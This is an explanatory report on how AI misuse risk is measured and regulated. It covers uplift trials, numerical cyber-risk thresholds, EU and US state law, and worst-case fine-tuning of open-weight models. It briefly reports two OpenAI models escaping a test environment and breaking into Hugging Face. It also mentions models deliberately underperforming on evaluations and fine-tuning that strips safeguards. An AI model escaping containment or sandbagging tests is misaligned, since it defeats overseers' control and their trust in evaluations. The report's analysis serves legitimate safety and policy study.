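Smith and colleagues add that nobody knows which stage of making a weapon is the greatest bottleneck, so testers may not know what to test. Writing a test can also be dangerous if it requires working out how to do something an attacker would need to do. Smith and colleagues propose starting with a broad review of the research and interviews with experts. If this identified a risky type of tool but did not provide enough information for a decision, red-teamers would examine that type of tool, and their findings would help others design automated tests.

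The last two of these objections also apply to general-purpose models. The first two matter less for them, because a few companies make the most capable general models and one test can often cover them all. Cost is also less of an obstacle to testing than it may seem. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $400,000 for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another set of biology questions. It argues that experienced staff are harder to find than money.

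The main argument for measurement is that experts who have never seen a novice attempt the work may confidently agree on the wrong answer. The laboratory trial measured what beginners can do without AI, which experts had long disagreed about. METR, whose account comes from one of the people who ran the trial, accepts that no trial can be the only basis for a decision. This one tested novices on known laboratory tasks, and METR expects trials with teams of experts working on new weapons to be much harder to design.

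Testers still need experts, both to choose the tasks and to examine the results. In the laboratory trial, specialists had to read notebooks and transcripts to discover how often the models had been wrong. The initial expert review that Smith and colleagues propose would help testers choose the right bottleneck to test, but an assessment that ended with that review could not reveal errors like those the forecasters made.

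METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. It also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, and to think in advance about what result would make them switch the safeguards on. Developers would still release models between trials based on quick tests and judgement. METR accepts this only where the danger in the meantime is tolerable and the developer can tighten the safeguards later, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the weights.

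## Turning expert estimates into a numerical limit on cyber risk

Trials and tests can show how much a model helps an attacker, but somebody still has to decide how much help is too much. Some researchers want to set a numerical limit on harm in advance. Experts would estimate how much harm a release is likely to add, and a developer or regulator would compare that estimate with the limit. Much of this work concerns cybercrime, because attacks are common and much of the damage can be measured in money.

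A numerical limit on cyber risk is a risk threshold. Unlike the capability thresholds in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, it sets how much harm is acceptable, given how likely that harm is. Two equally capable models are on the same side of any capability threshold, but they may be on opposite sides of a risk threshold if one developer offers its model only to vetted security firms and the other publishes its model's weights.

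### Expected harm

The basic quantity is expected harm, the average loss that people should anticipate over a year:

Expected yearly loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

In an invented example, criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 200 times a year before a model's release. Five per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $10 million, so the expected loss is $100 million a year. After the release, there are 300 attempts a year and 8 per cent succeed, which raises the expected loss to $240 million. The release has therefore added $140 million a year. If the rule allows an addition of up to $200 million, the developer may release the model.

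But nobody can observe the 8 per cent before the release. If one expert puts the chance of success at 6 per cent and another at 15 per cent, the addition is $80 million by the first estimate and $350 million by the second. Whether the release meets the limit then depends on which expert the developer asks.

If the two answers are combined, the result depends on the method. Their ordinary average is 10.5 per cent, which gives an addition of $215 million and exceeds the limit. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 9.5 per cent, which gives $185 million and meets the limit. To work as a fixed rule, the limit would need instructions for choosing experts and combining their estimates.

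### What developers had published by the end of 2025

No leading developer had adopted a limit like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic's policy, in the version before its 2026 rewrite, scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI's at 33 per cent.

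None of the twelve companies expressed the risk it would accept as a probability multiplied by a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm in deaths and dollars, but did not say how likely that harm would have to be for the company to hold a model back. xAI also named a level of damage, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, without a probability.

Published risk modelling, which traces how a model's abilities could lead to harm, was also limited. Meta scored highest at 41 per cent, because it described a threat scenario for each outcome it wanted to prevent. xAI scored 31 per cent, partly because it listed five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon with AI. No developer published scores for how probable or severe its scenarios were.

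These marks warrant some caution. The scorers work for SaferAI, which builds numerical risk models, so the marks partly measure how far developers are from SaferAI's preferred approach. SaferAI also helped write G42's policy, which came third. Stelling and colleagues read only the policies, so a developer that modelled risks privately would have received no credit for it.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, look only at cyber thresholds and find related faults. They object to undefined words such as "meaningful" and "material", and to cut-offs that treat a model as either risky or safe. They also criticise developers for judging new models by their marginal risk. A few developers had set numerical thresholds. The start-up Magic, for example, put one at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's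 cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure.

### The nuclear precedent

Supporters of numerical limits often point to nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop of 22 experts, describes the study as the first large-scale use of two methods for estimating the chance of a catastrophic failure.

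An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of cooling water, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that engineers typically combine the two, using fault trees to estimate the chance that each safety system in the event tree fails. If a reactor loses cooling water once in 1,000 years and the only backup fails one time in 100, analysts would expect a serious accident once in 100,000 years.

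In 1986 the commission set a target for such estimates, which was that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. The target gave engineers and regulators a common figure to argue about, though individual probabilities still required judgement.

The method suits reactors because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, and have records of how often pumps and valves break. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can make such a list for a general-purpose model.

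### How SaferAI asked its experts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, is the most detailed attempt to apply this approach to hacking. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, it calculates the number of attempts from the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. It then divides the attack into steps, such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data, and multiplies the chances of completing each step to get the chance that an attempt succeeds.

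The researchers first estimated the losses without AI from police figures, security companies' reports and news coverage. Then they asked experts how each quantity in the estimate would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task from a hacking test, because no data link test scores to actual crime.

SaferAI used structured expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting and combining experts' numerical estimates along with their uncertainty. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists about one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small businesses, and nine agreed to take part. The procedure had four stages:

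1. Working alone, each expert gave a best guess for each quantity, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They also wrote down their reasons.
2. The experts discussed their differences in an online workshop led by skilled forecasters.
3. Each expert gave a second and final set of estimates, again alone.
4. A computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for every quantity from the range that expert had given, and calculated the yearly loss. It did this many times.

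The result is a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure. If two of the nine experts expect far more damage than the rest, their estimates appear as a group of high values that an average would hide.

Each expert makes 50 estimates, one for each of ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, and Murray and colleagues say that the process takes weeks or months. The answers varied in quality. One expert estimated that a quantity would be three times lower with AI than without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer at every level of ability. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the size of losses than about the chances of success.

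For the other eight models, SaferAI replaced the human panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulating five experts with different specialities. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware model, where SaferAI had both kinds of estimate, Claude's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average. But its figures for attackers, attempts and losses were up to 70 per cent lower, and the humans' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as Claude's. A regulator who used the cheaper simulated panel might therefore approve a release that the human panel would have rejected.

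In the models, the best AI of autumn 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine kinds of attack and lowered them in the other two. Claude's explanation for the decreases was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the fall came from the method. Claude often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI, which cut out rare, very expensive attacks and so lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree.

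### Phishing as a Bayesian network

Expert estimates go out of date as models improve, so the Berkeley researchers propose using Bayesian networks to revise them. These are diagrams in which each node represents something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing affects the probability of another. When new evidence changes one node, a program recalculates the others. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but each covers one kind of attack, whereas the Berkeley approach is meant to include the wider conditions, such as defences, that determine whether risk crosses a threshold.

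The Berkeley paper uses phishing as its case study. It separates AI's effects into more realistic messages, better targeting of individuals, automated attacker infrastructure, and more attacks. It also considers how defenders can use AI to block phishing.

A small invented network shows how the updating works. Suppose experts think there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model writes phishing messages as well as a professional. They expect 10 per cent of recipients to fall for professional messages and 4 per cent to fall for ordinary ones, so the overall estimate for the model's messages is 5.8 per cent. Red-teamers then give the model a test that professional-level models pass 90 per cent of the time and weaker ones pass 20 per cent of the time. If it passes, the estimates can be updated without asking the experts again. The chance that the model writes like a professional rises from 30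 to 66 per cent, and the share of recipients expected to fall for its messages rises to about 8 per cent.

The network can also combine opinions with records of real attacks. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of observations that depends on how confident the expert is. Suppose an expert guesses that 6 per cent of attempts succeed, and this guess counts as 50 observed attempts. If investigators record 12 successes in 100 real attempts, the combined estimate is 10 per cent. The expert's guess affects the estimate less as records accumulate.

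This kind of network becomes harder to fill in as it grows. A node that depends on five yes-or-no conditions needs 32 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

### From expected harm to a cyber threshold

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), another group, Anterola, Ball and colleagues, tried to use expected harm to compare whole models and ways of releasing them. They note that developers' cyber thresholds have no common unit. OpenAI's describe what a model can do, Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and Anthropic has no cyber threshold. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. If every developer had to convert its threshold into expected yearly loss, outsiders could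 compare the thresholds.

In Anterola and colleagues' general formula, a model can add to the loss by increasing the number of attempts, the chance of success or the damage from each success. Their main calculation holds the damage per success fixed. They begin with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, and divide this among ten kinds of attack. One is ransomware against large companies, with 50,000 attempts a year, a 50 per cent success rate and a loss of $4 million per success, or $100 billion in total. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 10 per cent more attempts, and that 60 per cent of these 5,000 extra attempts would succeed, adding $12 billion to the annual loss.

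This counts only the extra attempts. If existing attackers also used the model, and their success rate rose from 50 to 60 per cent, the addition would be $32 billion. In the invented example at the start of this section, every attacker benefits, so counting only the extra attempts would reduce the addition from $140 million to $80 million.

Across all ten kinds of attack, the added loss comes to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model online. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the loss from each group of attackers by a number representing how much access each form of release gives them:

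| Form of release | Access compared with a public online service | Added yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public online service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Online service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Online service for vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's own staff only | Almost 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

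The reference point for these losses is $1 billion, a figure from a Californian law that applies it to a single incident, not to a year's total. Losses fall below it only for the last two forms of release. When release is limited to vetted users, the multiplier is lowest for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass the checks, and highest for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

Anterola and colleagues are open about how little of this anyone has measured:

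| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $500 billion in yearly losses | Estimate from surveys and security spending, with a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| 60 per cent success against large companies | Measured on a simulated network, where Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attacks |
| Division of losses among ten kinds of attack | Chosen so that the total comes to $500 billion |
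| Extra attempts, and success rates for other attacks | Mostly guessed |
| Multipliers for forms of release | Guessed |

The guesses determine whether some releases would be allowed. If the true multipliers for vetted users were a little more than three times the guessed ones, the estimated risk of releasing to those users would also exceed $1 billion. Even the measured success rate is doubtful. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimates from SaferAI's ransomware model for the separate steps of an attack, they got 8.4 per cent instead of 60.

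The total also distinguishes poorly between more and less dangerous models. About $50 billion of it comes from phishing, common malware and other attacks that need little skill, and the calculation assigns roughly that amount even to a model that never completes the simulated attack. A $1 billion limit would therefore rule out public access to much weaker models than Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues also left out AI's help to defenders. If that help prevented three-quarters of the added loss from low-skill attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, still far above the limit.

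Anterola and colleagues began with a risk threshold, but the minimum threshold they propose is a capability threshold that does not use the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards if a model completed the whole 32-step attack on the simulated company network at least once. The test would fix the number of attempts and the amount of text the model could process, because models succeed more often when they can work for longer. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview crossed this threshold in April 2026, whereas the earlier models in the comparison had never completed the attack. The researchers say the threshold would stand even if their estimates of harm changed, and that it should inform release decisions but not determine them.

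The rule is easy to check, but the result depends heavily on chance. A model that completes the attack one time in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35 per cent of the time and avoid the stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues tried to prevent a single lucky run from determining the result by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. With their method, however, a single success is enough to meet that requirement.

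They also tried to derive a threshold for biological weapons but could not, because no validated test covers the whole process of making and using such a weapon, and past attacks are too rare to provide a starting figure.

### Adaptive attackers and missing records

Unlike a broken valve, a criminal whose phishing emails stop working will try something else. Murray and colleagues mention Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly just steals them. A model of the older method would soon have been wrong about both the steps of an attack and the losses. Researchers can update their models often, but participants in the 2026 workshop doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up.

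There are also few records to check the estimates against. Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, but the AI catastrophes that matter most have not happened. Even for ordinary cybercrime, victims often don't disclose attacks, and public records rarely show whether the attacker used AI. Jackson and colleagues add that as more attackers use AI, it will become harder to find out how attackers perform without it.

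A precise total can hide doubtful assumptions. Many current risk models treat their inputs as independent, though an AI that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. Suppose experts give an AI a 50 per cent chance of completing each of an attack's four steps. If the steps are independent, the whole attack has about a 6 per cent chance of success. But if the experts' only doubt is whether the AI has a single skill that all four steps require, the same estimates imply a 50 per cent chance.

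The total may also be too low because researchers can model only some of the possible attacks. Workshop participants thought many current methods in effect produce a minimum estimate. A minimum is a poor basis for approving a release, since a developer could stay under the limit only because nobody had modelled the most damaging attack.

Supporters can fairly reply that people who decide without numbers make the same guesses, but where nobody else can see them. Anterola and colleagues' multipliers may be wrong, but they are much easier to challenge than a statement that the remaining risk is "acceptable". For example, a critic can question the multiplier for vetted users by asking for evidence about how often criminals get through the checks.

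Some decisions also need less precise estimates than a limit does. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give very different estimates of yearly losses even when the same safeguards would reduce losses most in both. If separate teams all found that vetting users prevented more harm than filtering answers, a developer could reasonably fund vetting first, even if the teams disagreed about whether losses from the release would stay under $200 million.

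## European, Californian and New York law: size thresholds and required procedures

Laws on advanced AI in the EU, California and New York place extra duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. Most of these duties call for judgement. Developers may still release models that pass the threshold. The laws set no limit on expected harm, which is far harder to calculate than training computation.

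### Counting the operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one addition) has "high impact capabilities" and so poses "systemic risk". Systemic risk is specific to the most advanced models and could do widespread damage to health, safety, rights or society. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many. A developer using 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the European threshold in about a month.

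People usually estimate the total like this:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in the training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to predict the next token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

| Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above the EU limit? | Above the state limits? |
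|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The 70-billion and 405-billion rows roughly match two of Meta's Llama 3 models. The estimate covers only the main stage of training, and developers must add the computation they use to improve the model afterwards.

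A developer can work out this total before the model exists. According to a passage in the Act cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons, training takes so much planning that developers should know in advance whether they will pass the limit, so they can tell the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, during training. Two people with the same training records should get nearly the same total, whereas a test score comes later and depends on the tester's skill. Small developers can also be fairly sure that the extra duties do not apply to them.

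### Why size is a poor guide to danger

The amount of computation needed for a given ability falls as training methods improve. If it falls to a third each year, an ability that takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations today would take about 5.6 × 10²⁴ in two years. That is well below the European limit, but the ability would be no less dangerous. Pinsent Masons discusses the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a challenge to the threshold. Its V3 model, in the first row of the table, competed with leading American models when it came out in December 2024, although its estimated training computation was only a third of the limit. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which saves much computation.

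A developer can also train a small model on text generated by a larger one. The EU total includes the computation used to generate that text, but the amount may be modest. Generating a trillion tokens with the 405-billion-parameter model would take about 8 × 10²³ operations, roughly 2 per cent of the computation used to train it. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on that text would bring the total to about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European limit.

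The training total also excludes the computation people use to run the model. A user may get much better results by running the model ten times as long on a problem, but the training total stays the same.

An inefficient developer may also pass the limit with a mediocre model, which would then be wrongly presumed to pose systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, explains that under the Commission's guidelines the developer can contest this presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk.

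The European Commission (2024) described the threshold as an initial way to capture the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It considers factors such as test results, training data and the number of users. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. By 2030, a small model that can help someone make a biological weapon may be far behind the leading models and therefore harder to designate, even though it will still be able to help make the weapon.

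The Commission must change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. The version of the Act dated 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵. In California only the legislature can change the number, though a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027.

### What the European Code fixes and what it leaves open

The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but it gives few details. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary procedure that developers can follow to show that they comply. Developers who don't follow the Code must still meet the Act's requirements.

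| Stage | What the Code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Four risks that every developer must assess | Whether the model poses other systemic risks |
| Modelling | Scenarios for each risk | How many scenarios, and in how much detail |
| Evaluation | The quality of the testing and the testers' access | Which tests to run |
| Estimation | That it covers both probability and severity | The method, and whether to use numbers or words |
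| Acceptance | That the criteria are written down and justified | How much risk is acceptable |
| Outside evaluation | That it takes place, with two exceptions | Which qualified evaluators to use |
| Reporting | The contents and the deadline | Whether to release the model |

The four compulsory risks are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. A developer must cover all four, even if it thinks some are more urgent than others. Anthropic's policy, for example, has no threshold for hacking, but the company has signed the Code, so it must define one for Europe. Signatories must also look for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

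For each risk, the developer describes how the harm might come about. It gathers evidence from sources such as past incidents, published research and expert interviews, then tests the model. The tests must include open-ended exploration as well as set tasks, so that testers might notice something unexpected. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most risks and methods. Each of OpenAI's outside testers spent 10 to 40 hours on GPT-4.

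Much of this depends on the phrase "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what most developers already do. Developers therefore have to improve their tests as the field advances, even if the Code stays the same. But they also have to work out what the phrase currently requires, and a regulator may disagree.

The developer next estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It may give a range of probabilities and a sum in euros, or call the risk "moderate", so two developers could both follow the Code and produce estimates that nobody can compare.

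### The developer's own limit

The Code leaves the most important decision, how much risk is acceptable, to the developer. For each of the four compulsory risks, the developer defines tiers of model capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allows a safety margin for problems such as weak testing or failed safeguards. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

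Suppose two companies have equally capable models that each complete a simulated attack on a corporate network in three out of ten attempts. The first company requires stronger safeguards for a model that succeeds at least once in ten attempts, and the second sets the threshold at five. Without those safeguards, only the second company can release its model. Both may have followed the Code if they have justified their thresholds and margins.

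CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees an advantage in making developers set their criteria beforehand, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance for risk when a release is due. This protection is limited because a developer may update its framework. It must record how and why it made the change, and show the new version to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, within five business days of approving it. Anthropic narrowed its security requirements eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The Code would not clearly forbid a change like that, but a regulator would have a dated explanation to question.

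Samwald and colleagues were more specific about model theft. A developer's security has to withstand attackers including a criminal group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The Code could have described a would-be bioweapon maker in similar detail, as Amazon did for its trial. Developers would still have had to judge whether a model gave that person too much help, but they would all have been considering the same attacker.

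### Outside evaluators and the report

A developer must bring in independent evaluators as well as using its own testers, with two exceptions. The first is for a company that searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody suitable. The second is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the procedure or was on the market before the Code. To qualify, the new model must score no more than trivially higher than the older one on quick tests, and there must be no other reason to think it more dangerous. This comparison takes little work, but it is unreliable if both models score near the maximum.

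After release, developers also have to give independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These protections should make evaluators less reluctant to criticise a developer.

The developer then sends a report to the AI Office. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion untrue. It must include the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test, and any available reports by outside evaluators. The developer may not redact its report unless national security law requires it, so the AI Office should see evidence that companies often withhold from the public.

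The report is due by the day the developer puts the model on the market. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full version up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The developer does not have to wait for approval, so the AI Office might find a serious mistake in the reasoning after millions of people have begun using the model.

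The public sees less, because developers publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still describes the summaries as a significant improvement, because several companies had published no safety framework.

Measures of this kind have some expert support. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 76 specialists rated 27 ways of reducing such risks and judged a wide range of them effective and technically feasible. The survey collected only opinions, so it could not show whether any of the measures had prevented harm.

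### Published promises in California and New York

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies much more on public disclosure. A developer with a model above the threshold and more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment and state to what extent outside evaluators took part, though it does not have to use any.

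The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely, so the developer has to judge what probability makes a risk "material". OpenAI's framework doesn't specify a probability either.

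SB 53 also lets California's attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own published framework. The developer can still weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that promises less therefore runs less legal risk, which may discourage precise commitments like those in Anthropic's first policy.

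New York's legislature originally went further. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard that courts would have had to interpret. The governor agreed to sign the bill on condition that it was amended to be close to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its results can't be judged yet. Neither state's law now specifies when a developer must withhold a model, whereas the European Code at least forbids a release that fails the developer's own criteria.

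All three systems have fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York allows 72 hours. The European Code has four deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
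| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Anyone can check whether a report was late, but it is harder to tell whether a company failed to report an incident. The laws also define incidents differently. In California, stealing a model's weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury.

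The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists an executive order of December 2025 and legislative recommendations of March 2026 among the Trump administration's efforts to remove what it considers obstacles to AI innovation. Neither document could repeal a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. States continued to legislate. By August 2026 three had passed laws requiring safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026), while Congress was still considering its own bills.

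### Who signed, and the first months of enforcement

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The list does not include Meta or the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Companies that have not signed must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

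The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion, a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but not these duties. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that rules for certain high-risk uses of AI will now start in December 2027 or August 2028.

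An incident in July had already raised doubts about how much developers would tell the AI Office. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese report on the start of enforcement. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Code's five-day reporting deadline covers serious cyberattacks involving a signatory's model, even during development, but in July the Commission could not yet fine anyone for missing it.

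The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These requests are an early step and do not show whether officials would overrule a developer that had called its model safe. To do that, officials would have to do much of the technical work with a small team, since the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

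### Microsoft's proposal for government testing

On 8 December 2026 Microsoft proposed that the US government test the most advanced models before release. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for these tests to be mandatory and for governments to set safety standards. Constantin's *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (2026) reports that the company's president, Brad Smith, wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that would let the government halt any frontier release it considers too dangerous. Under Microsoft's plan, officials would see the evidence first and could block the release, whereas under the European Code the developer makes the decision and reports its reasons.

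Smith compared the arrangement to the Food and Drug Administration's drug approvals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). He argued that self-regulation rarely keeps public trust as a technology becomes more dangerous. In September, six leading AI companies had agreed to voluntary safety standards that President Trump called "morally binding".

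In June, Anthropic proposed mandatory independent testing and a government power to block or delay dangerous releases. According to Quartz (2026), the proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. OpenAI has asked Congress for common tests, independent assessment and checks before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Large companies can afford such checks more easily than new competitors can, so they have a commercial interest in requiring them.

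Microsoft would require testing only at the "true frontier", a vaguer trigger than Anthropic's. It would also exempt open-weight models, to spare smaller developers requirements they could not meet. But this exemption depends on how a model is distributed rather than on the developer's size, and nobody can recall an open-weight model if testers have missed something.

Smith's plan would also ban private companies from making AI applications designed to break encryption, and from letting AI build ever more capable AI with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight. The encryption ban would be fairly easy to apply to a product sold for that purpose. But a general-purpose model with strong mathematical abilities might find a way to break encryption even though nobody designed it to. Officials would then have to judge the model by what it could do rather than by what its developer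 intended.

Government testing also needs enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised an earlier American proposal for compulsory evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, because CAISI could not have blocked a release and developers could have gone ahead if it missed its deadline. The institute estimated that there are about five leading developers. If each released four models a year, and a team needed 20 business days to test one model for one kind of risk, each risk would take 400 team-days a year, or nearly two full-time teams. Biology and hacking would each need that many. Without enough teams, a government with the power to block releases would have to delay safe models or approve some that it had not properly tested.

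## Open-weight models: releases that cannot be withdrawn

Microsoft's plan would exempt open-weight models from government testing, although developers cannot recall these models once they are released or see how people use them. A licence may forbid certain uses but is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

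Anyone who has the weights can also train the model a little more until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model to ordinary work. People have posted copies of many open models online with the safeguards removed, so a criminal who wants an unrestricted model does not need the skill to make one.

Assessors therefore have to judge the most dangerous version somebody could plausibly make. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates can be very misleading, as OpenAI's gpt-oss shows. On one set of questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had deliberately made harmful scored above the 20 per cent the company estimated for human experts.

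### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the company asked before the release. The first was whether attackers could modify the model to reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, the level at which OpenAI's policy requires strong safeguards. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

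In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made two harmful versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. OpenAI released neither. They assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve gpt-oss but not train an equally good model from scratch. They also used OpenAI's best training methods, which few real attackers could match.

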